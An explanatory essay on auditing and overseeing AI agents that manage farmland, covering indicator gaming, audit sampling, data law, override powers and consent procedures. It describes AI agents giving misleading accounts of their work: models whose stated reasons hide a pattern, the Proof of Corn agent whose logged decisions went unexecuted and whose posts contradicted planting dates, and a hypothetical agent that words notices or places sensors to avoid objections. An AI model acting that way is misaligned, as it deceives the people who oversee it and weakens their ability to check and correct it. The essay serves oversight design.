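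| Reading | Price (kg of wheat) | Purchases a year at that price | Purchases a year when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf area | 5 | 5.5 | 23.9 |
| Soil moisture | 5 | 4.8 | 25.2 |
| Nitrogen taken up by the crop | 20 | 0.6 | 19.9 |
| Nitrogen in the soil | 20 | 0.3 | 26.9 |
| Crop biomass | 25 | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| Random number | 10 | 0.2 | 23.5 |

At realistic prices, the agent spent about 77 kilograms of wheat per hectare on readings. It mostly bought the two cheap kinds and usually began near flowering, when the grain starts to form. Its median yield was 7.46 tonnes per hectare, compared with 7.30 for three fixed doses of fertiliser and 7.86 for an agent with free readings. When every reading cost 60 kilograms, the agent almost stopped measuring. Its median yield fell to 6.63 tonnes, and its yields varied greatly from year to year.

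All of these agents learned to apply the full 200 kilograms of nitrogen they were allowed. Better information therefore helped the environment indirectly, because the crop took up more of that nitrogen.

The purchases are less reassuring for the village, because the agent bought soil nitrogen readings, the ones most closely related to what might leach into the well, only about once every three years. That was sensible for an agent scored only on wheat and costs. An owner who wants ecological readings has to pay for them from a separate budget and keep the agent from cutting it. That budget also has to cover repeat samples, which the simulation doesn't need because it assumes that every measurement is exact and immediate.

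### When an indicator starts to pay

Rewarding the agent for an ecological indicator would give it a reason to measure, but would also give the agent, its owner and its developer a reason to raise the indicator by the easiest means available. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Forest carbon provides the clearest evidence of it because the payments have been large and outsiders have been able to check them.

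California lets polluting companies cover part of their emissions with credits from forest owners. An owner whose forest holds more carbon than the regional average for similar forests can immediately receive credits for the difference if they commit to keeping the carbon there for a century. When Grayson Badgley and colleagues recalculated those averages in 2022, they estimated that 29 per cent of the credits they examined, representing about 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, did not reflect real climate benefits.

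The trouble came from crediting forests against a regional average. Suppose a region contains equal areas of two kinds of forest, one that naturally holds 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare and one that holds 200, so the average is 150. Anyone who enrols the richer forest receives credits for 50 tonnes per hectare without changing anything, and nobody enrols the poorer one. This can happen even when everyone counts the trees honestly. An AI agent told to find profitable land for carbon projects would find such forests much faster than a human broker.

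California's air regulator disputed the analysis, but later work using other methods raised the same doubts. In 2023 Jared Stapp and colleagues looked for changes in logging on enrolled land and found little evidence of any. In the same year Thales West and colleagues examined 26 projects in six countries that sold credits for preventing deforestation. They compared each project with similar land outside it and concluded that only about 6 per cent of the credits they assessed represented real reductions. Verra, which certified the projects, objected to the choice of comparison land, and much of the argument is now about that choice.

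England has a broader indicator. Since 2024 most new developments that need planning permission have had to leave the habitat score at least 10 per cent higher than before. Leaving aside a small adjustment for location, the score of existing habitat is

units = area × distinctiveness × condition

The second factor depends on the type of habitat and the third on its condition. Ordinary field drainage is normally outside the scheme, but a developer building houses on the wet meadow would have to follow the scheme. The developer usually hires the ecologist who grades the habitat. If the ecologist graded the 5 hectares as medium distinctiveness (4) and moderate condition (2), the land would be worth 40 units and the developer would have to provide 44. If the ecologist graded the condition as poor (1), the developer would have to provide only 22.

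The formula can also reward exchanges that people might not want. In 2021, Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues reported on English councils that adopted the approach early. Developments there would reduce the area of green habitat by 34 per cent, in exchange for promises of smaller but better habitat later. They judged that nobody was likely to enforce about 27 per cent of the promised units. In 2024, Cicely Marshall and colleagues compared the score with field surveys and found that sites with higher scores had more plant species, but not more birds or butterflies.

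Promised features may be missing. For *Lost Nature*, a 2024 report for the campaign group Wild Justice, researchers visited 42 English housing estates and found only about half of the ecological features promised in the planning documents. Those estates predate the compulsory scheme, and the English evidence as a whole points to a rough formula and weak enforcement more than to deliberate cheating. A capable optimiser could exploit such a formula within the rules, by looking for habitat that scores well and costs little.

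### Checks outside the score

One remedy is to keep some indicators out of the agent's objective. The agent might be scored on yield and nitrate while an ecologist counts earthworms and lapwings. The ecologist's results go to the owner but are never used in training, so the owner can see if lapwings decline while the score improves. This protection weakens over time if a developer keeps discarding versions of the software that do badly on lapwings, because this selects for high lapwing counts even if the agent never receives them. The auditor therefore needs several indicators and should change them from time to time.

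Inspecting at random dates and places also helps, because an agent can learn to fertilise in the second week of May if an inspector always samples the stream in the first. Random inspections are particularly effective for software, because farms that run the same version tend to share its faults. If an update has caused damage on one farm in ten, visiting 22 randomly chosen farms gives a 90 per cent chance of including at least one damaged farm.

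Who pays the auditor also affects what gets reported. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. A farm software company that commissions its own ecological audit has the same conflict of interest as the factories that chose and paid their own auditors.

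Comparison plots help separate the agent's effect from the many other reasons birds and earthworms decline. Suppose bird counts per plot fall from 10 to 8 on land the agent manages, and from 10 to 8.5 on similar land that people still manage in the old way. About half a bird per plot can then be attributed to the agent, and the rest of the decline is probably due to weather or a regional trend. Someone other than the agent should choose the comparison plots at random, because the agent could pick the worst corners of the farm. Groundwater has to be compared with groundwater in another valley, because nitrate from two fields on the same farm may reach the same well.

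### How many plots a bird count needs

Comparison plots are useful only if there are enough of them. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a fall from 10 birds per plot to 8. The number of plots needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / (m₁ − m₂)²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average counts in the two groups, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances, which measure how widely counts spread around the average. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80 per cent power).

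If birds settle independently of one another, counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Then

n = 7.84 × (10 + 8) / 2² = 35.3

so the auditor needs 36 plots in each group. Real birds gather in flocks and prefer certain hedges. If that makes the variance three times the mean, the answer triples to 106 plots per group.

The example farm has only 205 hectares, but with 4-hectare plots the survey would need 288 hectares even in the optimistic case, and 848 in the flocking case. At $100 a plot, surveying the larger design once would cost $21,200, which is more than the farmer could earn in ten years by draining the meadow, at $2,000 a year.

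With 10 plots in each group, which is about what the farm could manage, the auditor would have a 32 per cent chance of detecting the fall in the Poisson case and only 14 per cent if the birds flock. The auditor would therefore most likely report "no significant change" even though a fifth of the birds had gone. In the flocking case, the count would have to fall from 10 to about 4 before the audit became reliable. The farmer, the agent's developer and the village should know this before anyone treats such a report as evidence that the birds have not declined.

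Pooling data from many farms solves much of the problem. A developer whose agent runs hundreds of farms could survey two plots on each of a sample of them, and two on each of an equal number of comparison farms. Each group would need 106 plots, or 53 farms, if the plots were independent. Plots on the same farm tend to resemble each other, though, so the second adds less information than the first. If the correlation between them is 0.3, each group needs 30 per cent more plots, or 138 plots on 69 farms. A large software company could afford this survey, which would be impossible for a single farmer.

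But a pooled audit measures the software's average performance across farms, which could hold steady while one farm loses its only orchid meadow. Rare and irreplaceable things need a direct check, such as a full count of the orchids, which avoids sampling error.

The 5 per cent level is also a convention. Where damage would be hard to reverse, an owner might accept a false alarm one time in five to get an earlier warning. This reduces the number of plots required from 36 to 21, or from 106 to 61. Testing many indicators at once makes false alarms more likely. With 20 unrelated indicators at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will signal harm when nothing has happened, so the auditor should name the most important ones in advance.

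### Auditing the decision as well as the result

Bird counts and well tests may not reveal a bad decision until years after the agent made it, but an auditor can examine the decision itself the next day. For each significant action, the auditor would want a record of the readings the agent had, the options it compared, what it predicted, the instructions and software version in force, and who approved the action. The record also needs independent evidence that the action took place, such as the spreader's own data or a contractor's invoice.

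The auditor can then check every irreversible action and a random sample of routine ones. A good result does not excuse a bad decision. If an agent spreads nitrogen before a forecast storm and gets lucky with the weather, the harvest will look the same as if the agent had been careful.

The agent's written reasons deserve some suspicion. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but gave other reasons for their answers and didn't mention the pattern. A farm agent could likewise write a paragraph about the village well and then choose the option with the highest profit figure.

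Replaying the decision gives better evidence. The auditor feeds the agent the same readings that led to its drainage advice but changes one fact, for example by moving the well from 200 metres away to 20 kilometres. If the advice stays the same over many runs, the well probably had little influence on it. The advice may still be right, since an agent could recommend keeping the meadow for the orchids alone, but the paragraph about the well would not explain why the agent gave it.

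### The log of Proof of Corn

Few farm agents publish their decisions, but the one used by the Proof of Corn project does. The entrepreneur Seth Goldstein started the project in January 2026 after an investor argued that AI could write code but not affect the physical world. *Can AI Grow Corn?* (Xu, 2026) describes the plan for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code to coordinate people to grow sweet corn in Iowa and sell it at a New York market by 2 August. A local farm operator did the physical work and planted the seed on 22 May.

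The agent has a written constitution, which according to Xu emphasises regenerative agriculture, sustainable practices and global citizenship. It also includes principles called fiduciary duty and human-agent collaboration, which the agent cites in its log.

Fifty entries in the log of the agent, Farmer Fred (2026), cover 4 to 16 June. Three record that nothing had changed, six record automatic posts on X, and 41 record decisions, all ending with the line "Executed: none". Most of the decisions concern an email in which the operator reported that planting was finished and asked about the monitoring equipment. Day after day the agent decided to answer it, often calling the matter urgent or critical.

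Lack of permission does not explain this, because the agent marked only six of the 41 as needing approval. The software may have failed to record actions that took place. Or the agent may have kept mistaking one email for a series of new ones, since the subject line it quotes never changes. On 12 June its estimate of the operator's wait rose from more than six days in the morning to more than seven at midday and more than eight in the evening. By then it had begun to call the delay a coordination failure. It twice resolved to take the problem to a "governance council", but those entries also record no executed action.

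The six automatic posts contradict the decisions because they all describe planting as still to come. At midday on 12 June the agent recorded that the corn had been in the ground for three weeks. Eleven seconds later the system logged a post in which the agent claimed to walk the plot every morning and to have the seeds waiting in its truck. The posts gave the soil temperature as 65°F on 8 June and as 55°F, still too cold for corn, four days later. Someone following the project only on social media would have misjudged the stage of the season by more than three weeks.

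None of these 41 decisions cites the ecological principles of regenerative agriculture or sustainable practices. Thirty-eight cite fiduciary duty, most of them together with human-agent collaboration, and the other three give no rationale. The ecological principles are missing partly because the agent was handling email rather than managing soil. Still, an auditor who had read only the constitution would expect them to appear in the record.

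Xu found the same gap between what the agent said and what it did. The agent had published the reporter's email address on its website and promised three times to remove it, but traces remained. The website described the agent as fully autonomous, but the agent wrote to Xu that three people were the real authorities, two of whom were copied on every email.

The June entries and Xu's profile, written in the spring, predate the harvest, so neither shows how much corn the plot produced or whether any was sold. But the timetable had already slipped. Sweet corn that needs 80 days and was planted on 22 May would ripen around 10 August, after the planned sale.

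Little was at stake on this plot, and the project deserves credit for publishing a log in which outsiders can find such faults. On a larger farm, the same faults could keep anyone from noticing that a sluice the agent had decided to close was still open. A simple program could have caught most of these faults by raising an alarm whenever a decision had not been carried out after two days or a public statement conflicted with the planting date.

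### Who holds the records

An auditor who wants to compare an agent's log with what the machines did needs the machines' data, which are usually stored on the manufacturer's servers. The farmer may have a login and a contract that give access to the data, but the village does not.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the user of a connected product, such as a tractor or a soil probe, a right to the data it generates, free of charge and, where feasible, in real time. The user can also tell the manufacturer to pass the data to someone else. A farmer could therefore have the fertiliser spreader's records sent straight to an independent auditor, who would then have much better evidence than a summary written by the agent.

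The law does not give enough access for a full audit. It covers the readings and the information needed to interpret them, but generally not conclusions that a company derives from them with its own complex software, which may well include the forecast behind a drainage proposal. The right also belongs only to the user, so villagers who suspect the farm of polluting their well cannot invoke it, and a farmer who would rather not know what the data show can choose not to request them.

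The EU's soil monitoring law, in force since December 2025, requires member states to use comparable methods to measure soil health, including carbon, compaction and signs of soil life. Governments have three years to write it into national law, and it places no direct obligations on landowners. The monitoring should improve the regional figures that an agent or auditor can use for comparison, but it will not replace an audit of an individual farm. The EU's existing soil survey planned about 41,000 sampling sites for 2022, roughly one for every 100 square kilometres, an area almost fifty times the size of the example farm.

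In the United States, the argument has been over who writes the technical standards. The House version of the 2026 Farm Bill called for "private sector-led interconnectivity standards, guidelines, and best practices" for precision agriculture and AI. It would also have paid farmers 90 per cent of the cost of adopting such technology under a conservation programme that normally pays at most 75 per cent. Pahnke (2026), vice-president of a small farmers' group that opposes the provision, objects in *The 2026 farm bill quietly hands big tech control over American farmland* that the public would pay for technology whose rules the industry sets for itself.

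Data-exchange standards of this kind could spare an auditor from decoding a different format for every manufacturer, but they do not determine what anyone measures. According to Pahnke, the technologies listed in the bill include satellite positioning, yield monitors and data management software. On a $20,000 system, the higher rate would cut the farmer's share from $5,000 to $2,000, and the conservation budget could end up paying for more precise yield measurements.

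The House language on standards is not law and will bind nobody unless Congress passes a final text that contains it. Reuters' *US lawmakers agree on farm bill text* (2026) reports that the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released an agreed text on 6 December 2026 and urged Congress to pass it by the end of the year. According to Cameron's *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (2026), the text is meant to pass alongside a spending package due by 11 December. The Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026) has a section on precision agriculture under the conservation loan programme, but that section concerns credit, not standards.

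## Who may stop or overrule the agent

An audit can show that an agent is polluting the village's well, but someone still needs the power to make it stop. An override is a decision by an authorised person or body that stops, delays, changes or reverses what the agent does. There are four main kinds:

| Override | Who could hold the power | What triggers it | How fast it must work | What it cannot undo |
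|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a machine | Anyone nearby | Danger to a person or animal, or a machine outside its area | Seconds | Spray already released, a tree already cut |
| Pausing an operation | Farmer, worker, water utility, regulator | A bad reading, a missing permit, a credible report of harm | Hours to days | Nitrogen already in the soil, a missed sowing date |
| Changing a rule | Farmer on private land, a public body or users' association for shared water | Repeated harm or new evidence | Weeks to months | Damage under the old rule |
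| Ordering repair | Regulator or court | Proof of harm and of who caused it | Months to years | A lost orchid population, nitrate already in an aquifer |

Many people can safely hold powers that take effect quickly, such as stopping a sprayer, because a ten-minute stop for a false alarm does little harm. A new rule or a repair order can cost a farmer thousands of dollars, so it needs evidence and a hearing.

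The farmer should be able to stop, pause and redirect the agent on the farm's own land. Stopping the agent has to leave the land in a safe state, since if someone switches it off while a sluice is open, the sluice may stay open all night. Farm workers should be able to stop any machine near them without losing pay, and to pause an operation until the farmer replies, because they are often the first to see dead fish in a ditch.

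A tenant may be the agent's principal for the length of a lease, but the landlord gets the meadow back afterwards, so the agent should drain it only if both agree. If the landlord runs the agent, the tenant needs the power to pause work that would damage a standing crop. A neighbour has a good claim to pause spraying when the wind blows towards their house, but not to choose the farmer's crops.

The villagers need a say before drainage work begins. A pause is useful to them against a fertiliser spill, but it does almost nothing against drainage. If nitrate takes ten years to reach the well, their readings won't show a problem until long after the contractor has left.

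### The stop button in machinery law

Machinery law mostly covers the fastest kind of override. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function may only let a remote supervisor start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the supervisor must be able to see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not run when the function is off.

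The machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect obstacles, or both, depending on its risks. The relevant obstacles are people, domestic animals and anything else that could endanger them or the machine's safe operation, which normally excludes a lapwing's nest. The regulation excludes most tractors, which fall under separate vehicle rules from 2013, but covers machinery mounted on them.

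The United States has no equivalent national rule. In 2022, staff of the Cal/OSHA Standards Board, which sets workplace safety rules in California, found that federal regulations did not specifically address autonomous farm equipment. A California rule from the 1970s requires an operator at the controls of any farm machine moving under its own power. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the operator may stand elsewhere on the machine only if the controls are within 10 feet and the speed is no more than 2 miles per hour.

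The board has rejected two petitions to change this. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that the state now allows driverless machines only where no workers are in the danger zone. Board staff have suggested permitting small, slow machines near people, requiring a safety driver or observer during tests, approving each machine before sale, or keeping the current rule. The staff found almost no injury data to guide the choice. Unions want evidence from Californian farms, but an industry representative told The Mendocino Voice that the current rule prevents anyone from collecting it. By late August 2026 the board had not formally proposed a new rule.

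These rules protect people near a moving machine. But they give nobody a way to challenge an agent that spreads too much nitrogen without endangering anyone nearby, or one that runs on a server in another country and recommends drainage.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a polluted well?

The EU's AI Act lists environmental protection among its aims, but its main duties, including human oversight, apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the current list of high-risk uses, which omits farming, forestry and nature conservation. The closest entry covers safety components in the supply of water, which fits a utility's treatment plant much better than a farm's fertiliser plan.

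AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. In July 2026 the European Union exempted machinery from the act's direct high-risk duties and put it in the same group as tractors. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Even these will probably not cover a program that chooses nitrogen doses, because a safety component is one that protects the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them.

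The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to the environment. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, on the Commission's draft guidance, explains that the reporting rules apply to incidents involving high-risk systems. If a farm agent polluted a stream, the rules would therefore usually not require a report.

Environmental law applies whether a person or the agent chose the dose. The EU's Nitrates Directive, for example, normally limits manure in vulnerable zones to 170 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year. A regulator can overrule the agent by enforcing that limit against the farmer, without knowing anything about the software.

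### Suing the wrong defendant in Iowa

A court can override an agent only if the person complaining has standing, which is the right to bring the case, and information about the harm, and if there is a remedy the court can order. Des Moines Water Works had plenty of information, because it measured the nitrate it had to remove. In March 2015 it sued ten upstream drainage districts, which are public bodies through which landowners pay for shared drains. The utility wanted damages and an order requiring the districts to obtain pollution permits and limit their nitrate.

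The federal court first asked the Iowa Supreme Court about state law, and in January 2017 that court replied that the districts were immune from damages and from almost any court order, because their only function was to keep water flowing off farmland. Two months later the federal court dismissed the whole case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2017) accepts that the utility "may well have suffered an injury". But under federal rules the utility lacked standing to bring its pollution claims, because the districts had no legal power to filter nitrate or change how anyone farmed, so winning would not have helped.

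A federal court dismissed the Des Moines Water Works (DMWW) lawsuit without deciding whether farm drains need pollution permits. Tidgren (2017), in *Why a Federal Court Dismissed the DMWW Lawsuit*, points out that the case had already taken two years and hundreds of thousands of dollars. The utility did not appeal.

Iowa's procedure for overruling drainage plans is designed for landowners, and the people who drink the water downstream have no comparable power. A repair that costs more than $50,000 requires a hearing, with a right of appeal, and landowners can block large improvements through a petition called a remonstrance.

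High nitrate and a jump in demand led to another lawn-watering ban for 600,000 people in June 2026 (Cramer, 2026, *High nitrate levels prompt a lawn watering ban for 600,000 people*). CBS News' *Water and cancer, once taboo in Iowa politics* (2026) describes how the restrictions helped make water an election issue. A new state law includes $25 million to expand nitrate removal at the regional utility, according to the Iowa Department of Agriculture and Land Stewardship's *Secretary Naig Joins Gov. Reynolds for Farm to Faucet Water Quality Bill*. This protects people who drink the water but puts much of the cost on the public.

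Control of a farm agent might be split among the farmer, the software company, a contractor and the landowner. Villagers who sued the contractor could face the same obstacle that the utility did. The law should name one party, most sensibly the farmer or landowner, who must answer any complaint and has the power to change what the agent does. That party could recover costs from the software company if the software was at fault.

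### Speaking for a river, a bird or a grandchild

Unlike the utility, future villagers and lapwings cannot hire lawyers, so somebody has to act for them. The Whanganui River has two guardians, one nominated by Māori tribes with interests in the river and one by the government. They can speak for the river without showing that they have lost anything themselves. Public bodies whose decisions affect the river must take its legal status into account.

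However, the guardians do not have a general veto. The 2017 law left existing private rights in place, and a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the headwaters under older permits. Wales has a similar arrangement for future people. Its Future Generations Commissioner can review public bodies' actions and recommend changes, to which they must publish a response, but cannot cancel their decisions.

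Both examples do better at settling who may bring a complaint than what can be done about it. A guardian for the wet meadow would need the right to see the agent's data and to appeal its decisions. An absolute veto would be hard to justify, because a guardian has to guess what orchids or unborn villagers need and nobody can vote the guardian out on their behalf.

### Consent before the work starts

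Indigenous communities have often heard about projects only after a government approved them. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls on states to seek their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. "Free" means without threats or bribes, "prior" means before approval, and "informed" means that the community understands the likely effects.

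The declaration is not a binding treaty, and governments disagree about whether it gives communities a veto. Regional courts have sometimes gone further. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled for the Saramaka people of Suriname, whose government had let companies log and mine their territory. The court held that large projects with a major impact there required the Saramaka's consent, given according to their own customs. The ruling came from outside the country, after much of the timber had gone.

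A forest agent can change after a community has consented to it, whereas a logging company's plan is fixed. For example, the community might agree to an agent that thins pine, and an update might later give that agent authority to build roads. Consent should therefore cover named actions in a named area, and lapse when the software, the objective or the permitted actions change significantly.

### Rules that water users make themselves

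The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight design principles. Successful groups have clear boundaries and rules that fit local conditions. The people affected can help change the rules, monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, the state respects the group's right to organise, and larger systems have several layers of organisation. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for the principles.

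In Valencia, Spain, farmers on the old irrigation canals elect judges from among themselves. The court meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral, hears disputes orally and usually decides them the same day. The farmers have standing because they use the canals, and they are well informed because they can see each other's gates.

Farms that pump from one aquifer could use the same model, with an association that caps total pumping and requires each member's agent to stay within its share. The model suits the meadow less well, because the farmer upstream does not need the village's water. Irrigators all depend on the same canal, so they can punish a neighbour who takes too much. Villagers would need seats in the association and support from a public body.

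### A procedure for the wet meadow

Suppose the farmer still wants to drain the meadow after the agent has explained what it could not assess. A public procedure could then run as follows:

1. On day 0 the farmer publishes a notice with a map, the depth of the drains, the expected profit of $2,000 a year, the effects nobody has assessed and the name of the official who will decide. Copies go to the 400 households, the neighbours, any tenant or landlord, the conservation authority and any Indigenous community with rights in the area.
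2. Anyone affected has 30 days to object, as does a guardian for wildlife and future residents. An objector has to describe a specific harm but does not have to prove it. No work starts in this period.
3. By day 60 the official, who works for the regional water authority and has no stake in the farm, approves the plan, approves part of it, orders a survey of up to a year, or refuses. If nobody objects and no public record shows a well or rare species at risk, approval can come on day 30.
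4. The official publishes reasons, including the evidence that would have changed the decision.
5. Either side can appeal to a tribunal within 21 days, and the tribunal decides within another 60. Work waits until then.

Without a survey, the longest case takes 141 days. If the official misses a deadline, the drainage should not go ahead by default, because it is nearly irreversible. The authority should pay the farmer for the delay, at about $5.50 a day on these figures. If the law requires an Indigenous community's consent, the official cannot approve the plan without it.

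England already has part of such a system. Owners who want to drain or plough 2 hectares or more of semi-natural land for farming must first ask Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, for a screening decision, which normally takes up to 35 days. If someone starts without permission, Natural England can order them to stop and restore the land.

### Hold-up, majorities, lost harvests and switching

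Someone with a veto can sell their consent. At 10 per cent interest, draining the meadow is worth $20,000 today, so a neighbour who would lose only $500 but could block the work for ever might demand many times that to agree. If four such neighbours each asked for $6,000, their demands would exceed the project's value and stop it. Under the procedure above, an objector can only delay the work and present evidence, so an unfounded threat is worth at most about one lost harvest. Objectors should also have to disclose any payment they receive for withdrawing.

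A local majority can be wrong to drain the meadow or wrong to keep it. The village might vote to drain it because the contractor promises jobs, while the few families with infants bear most of the risk from nitrate, or vote to keep it because somebody else pays. The procedure therefore weighs the reasons people give instead of counting votes, and allows an appeal to people outside the village. No majority should be able to waive the legal limit for nitrate.

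The cost of delay depends heavily on the date. If the farmer publishes the notice on 1 September and someone appeals, the answer may not come until January, which is too late to sow winter wheat and would cost up to $2,000. If the farmer publishes it on 1 March, the answer would come by late July even with an appeal. For aphids or a burst irrigation pipe, even a week is too long to wait, so the farmer should act under an agreed emergency plan and let others review the decision afterwards. A month's notice makes sense only for work that can wait and is hard to undo.

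An owner who dislikes all this may switch to an agent that never mentions it. Farm groups similarly claim that California's rule on driverless tractors is pushing investment to other states. The remedy is to apply the requirement to the land and the action instead of the software. A drainage contractor would have to see the official's decision before digging, whether the order came from a cautious agent, a permissive one or the farmer. The fine also has to exceed the gain. If the authority catches half of all illegal drainage, a project that gains the owner $20,000 would still be profitable on average with a fine below $40,000. These measures would not prevent owners from buying land in a country with weaker rules.

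### When the agent supplies the evidence

These powers protect people only if those who hold them know when to use them. Suppose the official sees only the agent's report, and the report would read the same whether or not the meadow filters nitrate. An official who relied only on the averages in the earlier survey example would approve drainage every time, so having the right to refuse would not protect anyone.

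This can happen without the agent lying. If a developer trains it to get plans approved quickly, it may learn that notices with vague wording about water attract fewer objections. It could also place the nitrate sensor above the field drain, or send a warning at harvest, when the farmer is busiest.

A regulator may not know that an agent is in use. Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner told The Mendocino Voice that the office does not register or inspect autonomous farm machines, keeps no list of them, and hears about new ones through growers, announcements and field days. A simple public register of agents that can order earthworks, pump groundwater or apply chemicals would be a first step toward oversight.

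Independent readings can also disappear for political reasons. Inside Climate News' *Iowa Counties Keep Water Quality Monitoring Afloat After State Funding Cuts* reports that a state senator who farms sponsored the 2023 bill that moved the money for river sensors to voluntary conservation work. According to Little Village (2026), a proposal to restore the sensor network's state funding failed in 2026, leaving the network dependent on counties and cities, although lawmakers approved $300,000 for the university institute that runs it.

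The village should own the sensor at its well, and the official should choose the surveyor who studies the meadow. Objections should go straight to the official, not through the farm's software, where an agent could summarise or delay them. The stop button needs its own circuit, so that pressing it cuts power to the pump even if the agent has calculated that the pump should stay on.
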